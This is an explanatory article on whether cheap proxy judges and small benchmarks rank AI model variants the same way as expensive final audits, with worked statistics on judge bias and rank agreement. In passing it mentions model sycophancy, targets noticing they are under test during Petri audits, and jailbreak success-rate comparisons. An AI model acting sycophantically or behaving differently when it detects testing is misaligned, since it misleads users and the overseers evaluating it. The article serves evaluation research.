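# Do cheap proxy evaluators preserve the ranking of design choices during development?

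## What is a proxy evaluator, and which decisions rest on it?

A proxy evaluator is a cheap test that a team uses to make decisions while developing an AI system. It stands in for a stronger, more expensive test that the team runs rarely, often only once, near the end. The proxy might be a small language model that grades answers to a few hundred questions, and the stronger test might be a panel of human raters or a set of long simulated conversations. Teams need proxies because they compare far more versions of a system than they can afford to evaluate with the stronger test. It is an empirical question whether teams choose the same versions using the proxy as they would using the stronger test, and this is separate from whether the two tests give similar scores.

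### A development loop

Suppose a team wants to rid a small chat model of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. The model praises weak essays and gives up correct answers when a user pushes back. The team could train it on examples of polite disagreement, change the reward in reinforcement learning, add factual questions to the training data, or rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Most of these fixes come in several strengths and can be combined, so after two weeks the team has 40 versions.

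Each version is a *variant* that differs from the others by some design choice. Sometimes the team runs an *ablation*, a comparison in which it removes or changes a single component to see what that component contributes. For instance, it might repeat its best recipe without the factual questions.

To score a variant, the team gives it 200 prompts that invite flattery. A small language model, the *judge*, reads each answer and marks it as sycophantic or not. A prompt and its answer are called an *item*. The prompts and the judge together are the proxy evaluator, and the variant's score is the share of its answers marked sycophantic. The team drops the variants with the worst scores, builds new ones from the best, and scores again. When one variant remains, the team runs its *final evaluator*, a long audit in which another model plays a user for many turns and a stronger judge reads the whole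 transcript.

The 200 prompts are the *selection set* because the team used scores on them to decide which variants to keep. Suppose the team had also put aside 200 other prompts before the first round. Those would be a *held-out set* only as long as the team didn't use them to decide what to keep. If it scored its five finalists on the held-out prompts and kept the best one, those prompts would become a second selection set.

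Real projects look much like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters. Each variant trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored it on benchmarks of around 200 examples each and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. Chen and colleagues used another benchmark, which the agents never saw, to choose which of the leading methods went on to the last stage, an audit with a tool called Petri. They call that benchmark "held-out" but add that it served as a validation set for this one choice. The audit was the clean test because they did not use it to select anything.

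This practice is common in AI development. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes building a 3-billion-parameter model through more than 100 ablations, with the rule that each should change only one variable. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists data mixes, training settings and which checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model) to ship among the decisions that developers base on benchmark numbers. Some of these choices are automated. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the training program scores the model five times per pass through the data and uses those scores to pick the checkpoint to keep.

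### How an evaluator becomes cheap

*SLMJury* (2026) gives the cost of a commercial judge as *N* · (α*B*<sub>in</sub> + β*B*), where *N* is the number of answers to grade, *B*<sub>in</sub> is the judge's input length, *B* is its maximum output length, and α and β are the prices per unit of input and output. In a development loop, *N* is the number of prompts times the number of variants. The team with 40 variants and 200 prompts needs 8,000 judgments for one round, and it pays again for every later round.

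A smaller judge costs less. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid $0.32 to grade 200 proofs with an open model and $32.45 to grade them with a frontier model. At those rates, 8,000 judgments would cost about $13 or about $1,300. Chat answers are shorter than proofs, so the team would pay less than that with either judge, but a hundredfold difference in price still affects what it can afford to run every day. Grayzel also points out that the judge has to stay fixed through a whole study while the models under test change, so researchers pay its price again each time they evaluate a new model.

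Using fewer items lowers *N*. Hugging Face evaluated most of its ablations on 1,000 questions per benchmark, accepting some extra noise in return for speed. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines replacing a benchmark with a much smaller subset, which earlier proposals had taken as low as 10 examples. Some methods learn which questions are most informative, whereas *MINCE* (2026) draws questions at random and chooses how many to use by simulating how far subset scores drift from full scores for a handful of models.

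A team can also save computation by replacing long conversations with single questions. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argues with the target model for up to 25 turns, and both models reread the dialogue at every turn. If all turns are equally long, the target reads 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 turns' worth of text in one conversation, compared with 25 for 25 separate questions. Tang and colleagues capped each of their two sets at 100 items for this reason. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has since handed to the evaluation nonprofit Meridian Labs, takes even more computation. Meridian's guide, *Inspect Petri*, describes three models: an auditor that invents a scenario and plays the user, the target, and a judge that scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy. The full default set has more than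 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns, and a run typically takes a few hours, so nobody runs it 40 times a week for a small model.

A proxy can also change the form of the verdict. Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and explain their decision on each one. A classifier can replace such a judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studies two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language-model judges in the comparison cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Mytsyk and colleagues removed the judge entirely. SYCON-Bench, a set of five-turn sycophancy dialogues, uses an external judge that was too slow to consult during training. They rewrote the dialogues to force a true-or-false answer, or a choice between two options, at every turn, so that a few lines of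 code can check the answers. They note that their numbers are therefore not comparable with the original benchmark's.

All of these savings come on top of an earlier one, which is replacing human evaluators with models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that human annotation is slow and costly and that annotators disagree, which makes it a poor fit for evaluation that has to run continuously during training. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using language-model judges for triage and for catching regressions, and checking their scores against human labels before basing any claim about quality on them.

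The flattery team's proxy takes several of these shortcuts at once, using a weaker judge, a single turn, and a model in place of a person throughout. If the proxy and the audit later disagree about a variant, the team won't be able to tell from that alone which shortcut caused the disagreement.

### Three uses of one score

The same number can serve three purposes, and they ask different things of the evaluator.

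The team may want to report a level, such as "12% of answers are sycophantic." Readers will take that figure at face value, so it has to be accurate. If the judge overcounts by five percentage points, the statement is false. Even with a perfect judge, the figure would mislead if the 200 prompts invited sycophancy much more than what real users write.

Choosing between two variants is in one way easier than estimating an absolute score, because the team needs only the sign of the difference, and an overcount that affects both variants equally cancels out. For this reason, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* tells Petri users to give more weight to differences between runs than to absolute scores, and to redo every side of a comparison if the rubric changes. Choosing is also harder in one way, because the *gap*, the difference between the two variants' scores under the final evaluator, may be small.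 An evaluator that is accurate to within four points is good enough for a rough public figure but close to useless for comparing variants two points apart. Meridian Labs warns that weaker judges give noisier scores, which can hide real differences between models.

When a team chooses the best of 40 variants, only the top of the list matters. A muddled order among the worst 30 doesn't affect the choice, though it would lower a rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement between two orderings. The highest of the 40 scores tends to be inflated by luck or a quirk of the judge, and this matters more when there are more candidates. Chen and colleagues attach this caveat to their own best method, the top scorer among roughly 150.

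### Noise and bias

Two kinds of error can keep a proxy score from matching the verdict it should predict. One is *sampling noise*, the chance variation in the score that would appear with another 200 prompts of the same kind or a second set of answers from the same model. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent items, its typical size (the standard error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 12% and *n* at 200, that is 2.3 percentage points, so a range of roughly 7.5% to 16.5% is compatible with the data. With 25 items, the minimum that Chen and colleagues accepted for a benchmark, it would be 6.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so 800 items would bring it down to about 1.1 points.

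The measured difference between two variants is also noisy. Suppose variant A flatters on 24 of the 200 prompts and variant B on 16, a difference of four percentage points. If each variant had answered different prompts, the standard error of that difference would be 3.0 points. Using the same prompts for both reduces the error, because some prompts tend to elicit flattery from both variants. If both flatter on 10 prompts, only A on 14 and only B on 6, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. This takes no extra prompts, but the four-point difference is still less than two standard errors.

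*Bias* is error that remains however many items the team adds. For example, the small judge may miss hedged flattery or mistake ordinary warmth for sycophancy. Whether this changes the team's choice depends on how the bias differs across variants. Suppose the final evaluator, applied to unlimited items, would put variant A at 10% and variant B at 12%. A judge that adds five points to everything reports 15% and 17%, and the team still picks A. A judge that misses half of B's flattery, because B was trained in a way that made it hedge, reports 10% and 6%. The team then picks B, and a larger prompt set would only make it more confident in that choice. The part of the bias that differs from one variant to another is called *variant-specific bias*.

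Such bias might arise in a sycophancy score because the score ignores other qualities of an answer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good answer corrects the belief and is kind about the humiliation. A model that coldly lectures on physics fails this user, but a score that measures only sycophancy would count its answer as an improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues guard against a cruder case. Their score counts how often the model changes its answer when the user states an opinion, so a model that always answers "true" gets a perfect score of zero. They catch this by tracking accuracy, which drops to about one half on a balanced set of questions.

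A judge's accuracy on single answers therefore doesn't show whether it can choose between variants. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy on single answers, which depends on how many mistakes the judge makes, from the ranking of systems, which also depends on which systems' answers it misjudges. A judge can be right most of the time and still favor one system enough to rank it wrongly.

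### The final evaluator is a reference

The team wants to predict the final evaluator's verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. In a Petri audit, the auditor may fail to set up a coherent scenario, the scenario may be implausible, or the target may notice that it is in a test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check for these problems before reading any other score. If the target notices the test, as Anthropic explains, the researcher no longer sees how the model behaves in general. An audit of a few dozen conversations also has sampling noise, and its judge has biases. Meridian Labs describes one partial check, which is to have a second judge score the same transcripts.

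Human verdicts are also partly a convention. Gera and colleagues judge their judges against a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and acknowledge that this assumes a good judge would agree with that ranking. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks and audits "only proxies for deployment misalignment", meaning misbehavior in real use. So when the cheap judge and the audit pick different variants, the cheap judge may be right. To find out, the team would need a third source of evidence, such as a careful human reading of the transcripts where the two disagree.

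## How can two evaluators agree on average scores and disagree on which variant is better?

In the arithmetic below, we treat the final evaluator's verdicts as correct and count every disagreement as a proxy error. The two evaluators agree on average scores when the proxy's errors cancel out across the variants. They agree on order when the proxy's errors differ from one variant to another by less than the variants' final scores do. A proxy can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other.

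### What cancels in a comparison

Write the proxy's score for variant *i* as

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *T*<sub>i</sub> + *c* + *b*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>

Here *T*<sub>i</sub> is the true score, the one the final evaluator would give with unlimited items. The offset *c* is the proxy's average error, which it adds to every variant alike. The variant-specific bias *b*<sub>i</sub> is the systematic error left over for variant *i*, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is sampling noise. Subtracting the score of another variant *j* gives

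*S*<sub>i</sub> − *S*<sub>j</sub> = (*T*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>j</sub>) + (*b*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>) + (*e*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>j</sub>)

An error that shifts every variant's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Suppose three variants have true scores of 80, 76 and 71 out of 100. A judge that is ten points too strict gives them 70, 66 and 61, which keeps them in the right order. Another judge gives them 77, 79 and 71. Its average matches the true average and its largest error is three points, but it ranks the second-best variant first.

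Adding items shrinks only the sampling error *e*, so the proxy still ranks the worse of two variants higher if its bias favors that variant over the other by more than the true gap between their scores. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that even when bias varies between models, the ranking is preserved if the error on each model is less than half the smallest gap between any two. For two variants 20 points apart, the order is therefore safe if the bias on each is under ten points, but if they are only two points apart, this guarantee requires a bias of under one point on each.

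### How a yes-or-no judge reverses an order

Many judges in alignment work answer yes or no: the response is sycophantic or it isn't. Let *a* be the variant's true rate of misbehavior. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving answers that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

reported rate = *a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR

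Both error rates can differ between variants, because training methods change how a model phrases its answers. Suppose variant A hedges its flattery, so the judge misses much of it, while variant B is chatty, and the judge sometimes mistakes its friendliness for sycophancy.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 16% | 18.0% |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.85 | |
| FPR | 0.03 | 0.08 | |
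| Sycophantic answers flagged (share of all answers) | 14.0% | 13.6% | |
| Innocent answers flagged (share of all answers) | 2.4% | 6.7% | |
| Reported rate | 16.4% | 20.3% | 18.4% |

The two evaluators' averages are less than half a point apart, but B is truly four points better than A, and the judge scores it four points worse. The judge understates A's rate by 3.6 points and overstates B's by 4.3, so its bias differs between the variants by almost eight points, about twice the true gap between them. A developer could not detect this from the judge's accuracy, because it labels 91.6% of A's answers correctly and 90.9% of B's.

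None of this could happen if the judge made errors at the same rates on both variants. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that in that case

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) · true gap

The factor TPR − FPR is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When *J* is between 0 and 1, the reported gap is smaller than the true one but has the right sign. With a TPR of 0.775 and an FPR of 0.055 on both variants, the midpoints of the rates in the table, the four-point gap would shrink to 2.9 points and the team would pick B. The bias would still differ between the variants, because the same error rates would apply to different numbers of sycophantic and innocent answers, but it could not reverse their order.

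Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument about red teaming, in which testers attack a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Researchers compare attack success rates (the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved) and conclude that one model is safer than another or one attack stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that a comparison is sound only if the two probabilities describe the same kind of event and the judge measures both validly.

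Two success rates can be probabilities of different events. One team of researchers reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For its own attack, it sampled 392 answers per prompt and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the rival, it sampled only one answer per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A development team would make the same mistake if it sampled one variant once per prompt and another several times.

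Chouldechova and colleagues use the reported-rate formula above to imagine two equally safe systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Reporting a difference between equally safe systems is a milder failure than reversing their ranking, but the same error rates would reverse the ranking if the second system were slightly safer.

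They also point to signs that real judges behave this way. In one jailbreaking study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. At least one judge has the order wrong, but we can't tell which from these numbers. The same study noted that its judges often misread a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Another group found that attack success rates fall as answers get longer, which Chouldechova and colleagues think may reflect judge error. Such errors could distort comparisons of training methods, since a new method can easily change the length of a model's answers.

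*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two judge models reversed the correct order of two other models. The correct order was known because the task was MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with an answer key. On its biology questions, Gemma 3 12B is 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with confidence intervals well away from zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, so it could barely tell right from wrong, and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.18 and 0.53 respectively. Because the two judges agreed, checking one against the other would not have revealed the error.

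Fiedler's mathematics questions are a subtler example. The two models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the judges' *J* values for the two models were close enough that the difference could have been due to chance. But the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind.

Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily fix the ranking. The classical correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, estimates TPR and FPR from labeled examples, subtracts the expected false alarms and divides by *J*. If the team estimates these rates once and uses them for both models, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by the same positive *J*, so it keeps its sign and grows. In the biology comparison, the correction turned Mistral Large's 12.7-point difference in the wrong direction into a 33-point one. No correction that applies the same increasing function to every variant's score can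 change their order. Estimating error rates separately for each variant could change it, but this requires labels for each variant, and with this formula Fiedler got intervals too wide to be useful.

A judge that is weaker than the variants it grades can completely reverse their order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, where the judge grades each variant by comparing its answer with the judge's own. The proof assumes that every variant is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. The judge then marks a variant wrong only when the variant is right and the judge is not. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a variant that is right on 85% scores 95%, and a variant that is right on 90% scores only 90%. The assumption is strict, and real models meet it only roughly. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B, which is 79%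 accurate on the MMLU exam benchmark, to supply the labels for grading ten leading models from mid-2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not completely reversed.

Unequal errors often distort a comparison without reversing it. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another, though with 48 answers per prompt that spread could be chance. When a separate language model relabeled 300 matched cases, the estimated increase in unsupported claims after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge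 fell from 9.3 points to 2.3, and the new interval included zero. The scorer would have led a researcher to exaggerate an effect, and perhaps to report one that didn't exist, but none of the three comparisons changed sign.

### Agreement on single items

Developers usually validate a judge on individual items, by comparing its labels with those of people or a stronger model. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the two agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for luck:

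κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater says yes. In the example of variants A and B, kappa is 0.72 on A's answers and 0.69 on B's. Many developers would be content with such a judge, and it picks the wrong variant.

Dorner and colleagues work out how much agreement would guarantee the correct order even in the worst case, where all of a judge's errors raise one variant's score and lower the other's. If the judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of items for every variant, the order is certain only for score gaps larger than 2(1 − *r*). At 91% agreement, that means 18 points. For a two-point gap, the judge would need 99% agreement on every variant. Real errors are seldom this one-sided, but you can't rule that out from an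 accuracy figure alone.

High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. Suppose a poor judge flags 55% of sycophantic answers and 35% of non-sycophantic ones, whatever the variant. Its accuracy is about 63% and its kappa on variant A is 0.15, yet it reports sycophancy rates of 39.0% for A and 38.2% for B, which is the correct order. Because the reported gap is only 0.8 points, a team using separate prompts for each variant would need about 30,000 per variant for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 740 for a perfect judge. A weak judge whose error rates are the same for every variant is therefore usable only if items cost very little.

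*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a similar case, in which one judge had a kappa of 0.27 against human votes but a rank correlation of 0.89 across nine systems.

Another problem with using accuracy to choose a judge is that it depends on how common misbehavior is in the labeled set. If 8.3% of the answers break the rules, a judge that never flags anything is 92% accurate. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on a set with that rate. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 and a *J* of 0.61, and the second had an accuracy of 0.90 and a *J* of 0.49. Kappa also shifts with the mix of cases. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed, which equals (*J* + 1)/2. The first judge scores higher on this measure despite its lower accuracy.

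The recommendation is sound as a rule of thumb, but incomplete. The judge with the higher *J* in this pair also raises more false alarms, which add noise, so a small gap between variants would span about the same number of standard errors under both judges. In simulations with three random judges and five models, Collot and colleagues found that balanced accuracy had a 75.2% success rate at identifying the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Each simulated judge had the same error rates on all five models, so the simulations cover noise and shrinkage but not the variant-specific bias that can reverse a ranking.

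Scores on a scale raise the same difficulty in another form. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied best-of-*n* selection, in which a system produces several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the one to use. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four reasonable answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. To see what the judge was worth for choosing, Landesberg computed

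recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

with each quality averaged over prompts. The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, where blind choice among four would manage about 25%.

Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Both the judge's scores and the reference scores reflected these differences, which raised the correlation but didn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average, Landesberg found a correlation of only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of the pairs it had to separate were tied.

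As the algebra predicts, recalibrating the scores did not improve the judges' choices. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery unchanged. When there were only two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly worked better, reducing ties from 60% to 4% and raising recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a smaller test with four answers, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% of the gain when it compared every pair and 26% when it scored answers one at a time.

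Choosing a variant is easier than choosing an answer in one respect, because a variant's score is an average over hundreds of prompts, and averaging cancels much of the error on single answers. Landesberg accepts that overall correlation can be a suitable measure for ranking whole systems. But a team can still be misled if it pools all its items. With 40 variants and 200 prompts, it could correlate 8,000 scores from the small judge with 8,000 from a stronger one and get a high correlation mostly because both judges give lower scores on the same hard prompts. The relevant correlation for choosing a variant is between the two judges' sets of 40 averages.

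### Measures of agreement on order

To measure that agreement directly, have both evaluators rank the same *n* variants. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Let *C* be the number of pairs for which the proxy and the final evaluator name the same winner, and *D* the number for which they name different ones. If there are no ties,

Kendall's τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*<sub>i</sub>² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

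decision accuracy = *C* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

regret = *T*<sub>best</sub> − *T*<sub>chosen</sub>

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between variant *i*'s two ranks. Tau and rho are both 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. A version called tau-b allows for ties. Decision accuracy carries the same information as tau on a more readable scale, since it equals (τ + 1)/2. Regret uses the final evaluator's scores and is the only one of the four that depends on how far apart the variants are.

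In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) applied decision accuracy to model-training experiments. They trained language models of 14 sizes on 25 data recipes and measured how often comparing small models correctly predicted which of two recipes would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Comparisons between 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of the pairs, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6.

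Two of their findings distinguish predicting scores from predicting order. Eight methods forecast the large model's score by fitting a curve through several model sizes, but for the same computation they led to no better decisions than ranking the small models at one size. On about half of the ten benchmarks, the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer predicted the winning recipe better than the small model's accuracy did, even though accuracy decided the winner at full size. A proxy on a different scale from the final measure can evidently order variants better than one on the same scale.

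Tau and decision accuracy weigh every pair equally, and a team that wants one winner does not. Suppose six variants have true scores of 90, 84, 82, 80, 78 and 76, so the true order is ABCDEF. Here are three orders that a proxy might give:

| Proxy's order | τ | ρ | Decision accuracy | Variant chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDFE | 0.73 | 0.89 | 87% | B | 6 points |
| ABDCFE | 0.73 | 0.89 | 87% | A | 0 points |
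| AFEDCB | −0.33 | −0.14 | 33% | A | 0 points |

The orders BACDFE and ABDCFE each swap two pairs of neighbors in the true order, ABCDEF, so they have the same tau and rho, but only ABDCFE puts the best variant, A, first. The order AFEDCB also puts A first, even though it gets two thirds of the pairs wrong. No team should trust a proxy that produces such an order, because its correct first choice doesn't come from any general ability to order variants.

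Regret measures how many points the team loses by picking the wrong variant. Picking B loses six points here, and would lose half a point if A and B were that close. Landesberg's recovery divides the regret by the average regret of a random choice and subtracts the result from 1. The six scores average 81.7, so picking B recovers only 28% of the possible gain over a random choice, even though B is second best.

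Tau and rho can also disagree about which of two proxies ranks variants better. Rho squares the rank differences, so one long displacement lowers it more than several short ones. If a proxy moves the best of six variants to the bottom and keeps the rest in order (BCDEFA), tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.14. If it reverses the order within the top three and within the bottom three (CBAFED), tau is 0.20 and rho is 0.54.

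All of these measures also depend on which variants are compared. The correlation for Landesberg's judge rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when the data included deliberately unhelpful answers, although the judge was no better at separating the reasonable ones. Computing tau only on close pairs avoids this inflation.

Often a team only has to decide whether to keep one proposed change to a baseline. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) offers measures for this case, taken from web experiments in which a company uses an early signal such as clicks to predict a long-term outcome. The proxy rule is to ship a change if its early effect is positive, and the ideal rule is to ship it if its long-term effect is positive. A false positive is a change shipped under the proxy rule but not under the ideal rule, and a false negative is the reverse. *PROXIMA* reports false positives as a share of the changes shipped under the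 proxy rule, and false negatives as a share of the changes that would ship under the ideal rule. Regret is the average long-term loss from using the proxy rule instead of the ideal rule.

Separating the two mistakes is useful because the final audit may expose a worthless change that a team kept during development, but it won't reveal a good one that the team dropped, since dropped variants never reach the audit.

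Amudala's results show why such rates should be compared with a baseline. The best proxies agreed with the ideal rule in 98.4% of decisions, averaged over two sets of simulated experiments. But the ideal rule shipped 50 of 50 changes in one set and 29 of 30 in the other, so a rule that shipped every change would have had the same agreement rate.

The number of variants limits what any of these measures can establish. Five variants make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes tau by 0.2 and decision accuracy by ten points. Of the 120 possible orders of five variants, 14 get at least eight pairs right, so a proxy that ranks at random has a 12% chance of a decision accuracy of 80% or more. Ten pairs are also too few to distinguish a mediocre proxy from a good one. Even if the pairs were independent, a proxy that is right 70% of the time in the long run would get eight or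 more right in 38% of trials, and one that is right 90% of the time would get eight or fewer right in 26%. The pairs are not independent, because each variant appears in four of them, and misjudging one variant can make all four wrong. Checking whether the proxy found the winner gives only one yes-or-no result, and a random guess has a one in five chance of being right.

Comparing more variants helps, though slowly. Han and Kim had nine systems and 36 pairs, and still could not tell from tau alone whether a judge's disagreements with human voters were systematic or random. Magnusson and colleagues had 25 recipes, which make 300 pairs. Their reference order was itself uncertain, because retraining the same recipe with different random seeds could give accuracies with a standard deviation of up to two points, so they averaged three full-size runs per recipe before naming any winner.

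## How well do cheap judges rank systems that differ widely?

The hope that a crude evaluator can still rank systems correctly predates language models and comes from research on document search, in which human assessors mark which documents are relevant to a query. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared assessors who had marked the same documents. The assessors disagreed about many documents, but the ranking of the search systems stayed largely the same whichever assessor's marks she used.

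This result may not carry over to language-model judges. In document search, each mark applies to a document, so an assessor who is too generous about one document helps every system that returned it. A language-model judge instead reads text that a single system wrote, and its errors can depend on that system's style. Two studies have compared judges' rankings with human votes, with rather different results.

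### JuStRank

Gera and colleagues collected answers from 63 systems to the 500 prompts of Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and had 48 judge set-ups score every answer. Eight of the set-ups were reward models, which are trained to return a single number for an answer's quality. The other 40 came from ten language models, each used in four formats. Depending on the format, the judge graded the answer from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", said yes or no to whether the answer was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or compared the answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. Gera and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the order of 59 of these systems on Chatbot Arena, computed from about 300,000 human votes on hard English prompts.

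The best set-up, Qwen2.5 72B choosing among five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. That corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 91%, with roughly 150 of 1,711 pairs ranked in the wrong order. The result is slightly inflated because it is the highest from well over a hundred combinations of judge, format and averaging method.

Size was a poor guide to ranking ability. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.82, as high as GPT-4o at its best and slightly above Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times larger. The format also made a large difference, as these values of tau show:

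| Judge | Grade 0–100 | Five labels | Yes or no | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 | 0.794 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.700 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.805 | 0.787 | 0.672 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 0.677 |
| Mistral Large | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.369 | 0.725 |

The statistical analysis by Gera and colleagues suggests that the best format for a judge depends heavily on the model. This differs slightly from their own conclusion that the format matters nearly as much as the choice of model. They report partial eta-squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the variation due to the other factors is set aside. It was 0.81 for the model, 0.51 for the format and 0.78 for the interaction between them, which reflects how much the effect of the format depends on the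 model. For example, GPT-4o mini ranks systems better than GPT-4o when both give grades, and much worse when both make comparisons. A team that switches its small judge to comparisons because it read that they work best could easily end up with a worse ranking.

The method for combining 500 scores into one number made no significant difference on average, but it mattered a great deal for some judges. Mistral Large in the yes-or-no format had a tau of 0.73 when its scores were averaged and 0.42 when each system's score was its share of wins over the others. Scores in this format tend to be very close to 0 or 1, and counting wins gives a difference of 0.001 the same weight as a difference of 0.5, which probably explains the drop.

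Judges that were better at assessing individual answers were not reliably better at ranking systems. Some judges that scored higher on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, ranked systems less accurately. This comparison is imprecise because the language models received somewhat different instructions in the two tests and some reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench.

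The judges and the voters assessed the same systems on different prompts and answers, because Chatbot Arena's public data did not include the ones behind these votes. This mismatch probably lowers every tau. Gera and colleagues assume that the two sets of prompts are similar enough, since the makers of Arena Hard designed it to match Chatbot Arena's prompts. Some of the 150 wrong pairs may still come from the difference in prompts.

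### Decisiveness and bias

Gera and colleagues compared judges' win rates with those of human voters to find out why some judges rank systems better than others. A judge's win rate for system A over system B is the share of prompts on which it scores A higher, excluding ties. Across 968 pairs of systems, many judges had more extreme win rates than the voters. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

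They call this *decisiveness* and measure it by fitting a curve that maps human win rates to the judge's. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. An α of 1 leaves win rates unchanged, and higher values push them toward 0 or 1. At α = 2, a human win rate *w* becomes 3*w*² − 2*w*³, so 80% becomes 90% and 60% becomes 65%. At α = 5, 60% becomes 73%. The judges' α values ranged from 0.6 to 5.5.

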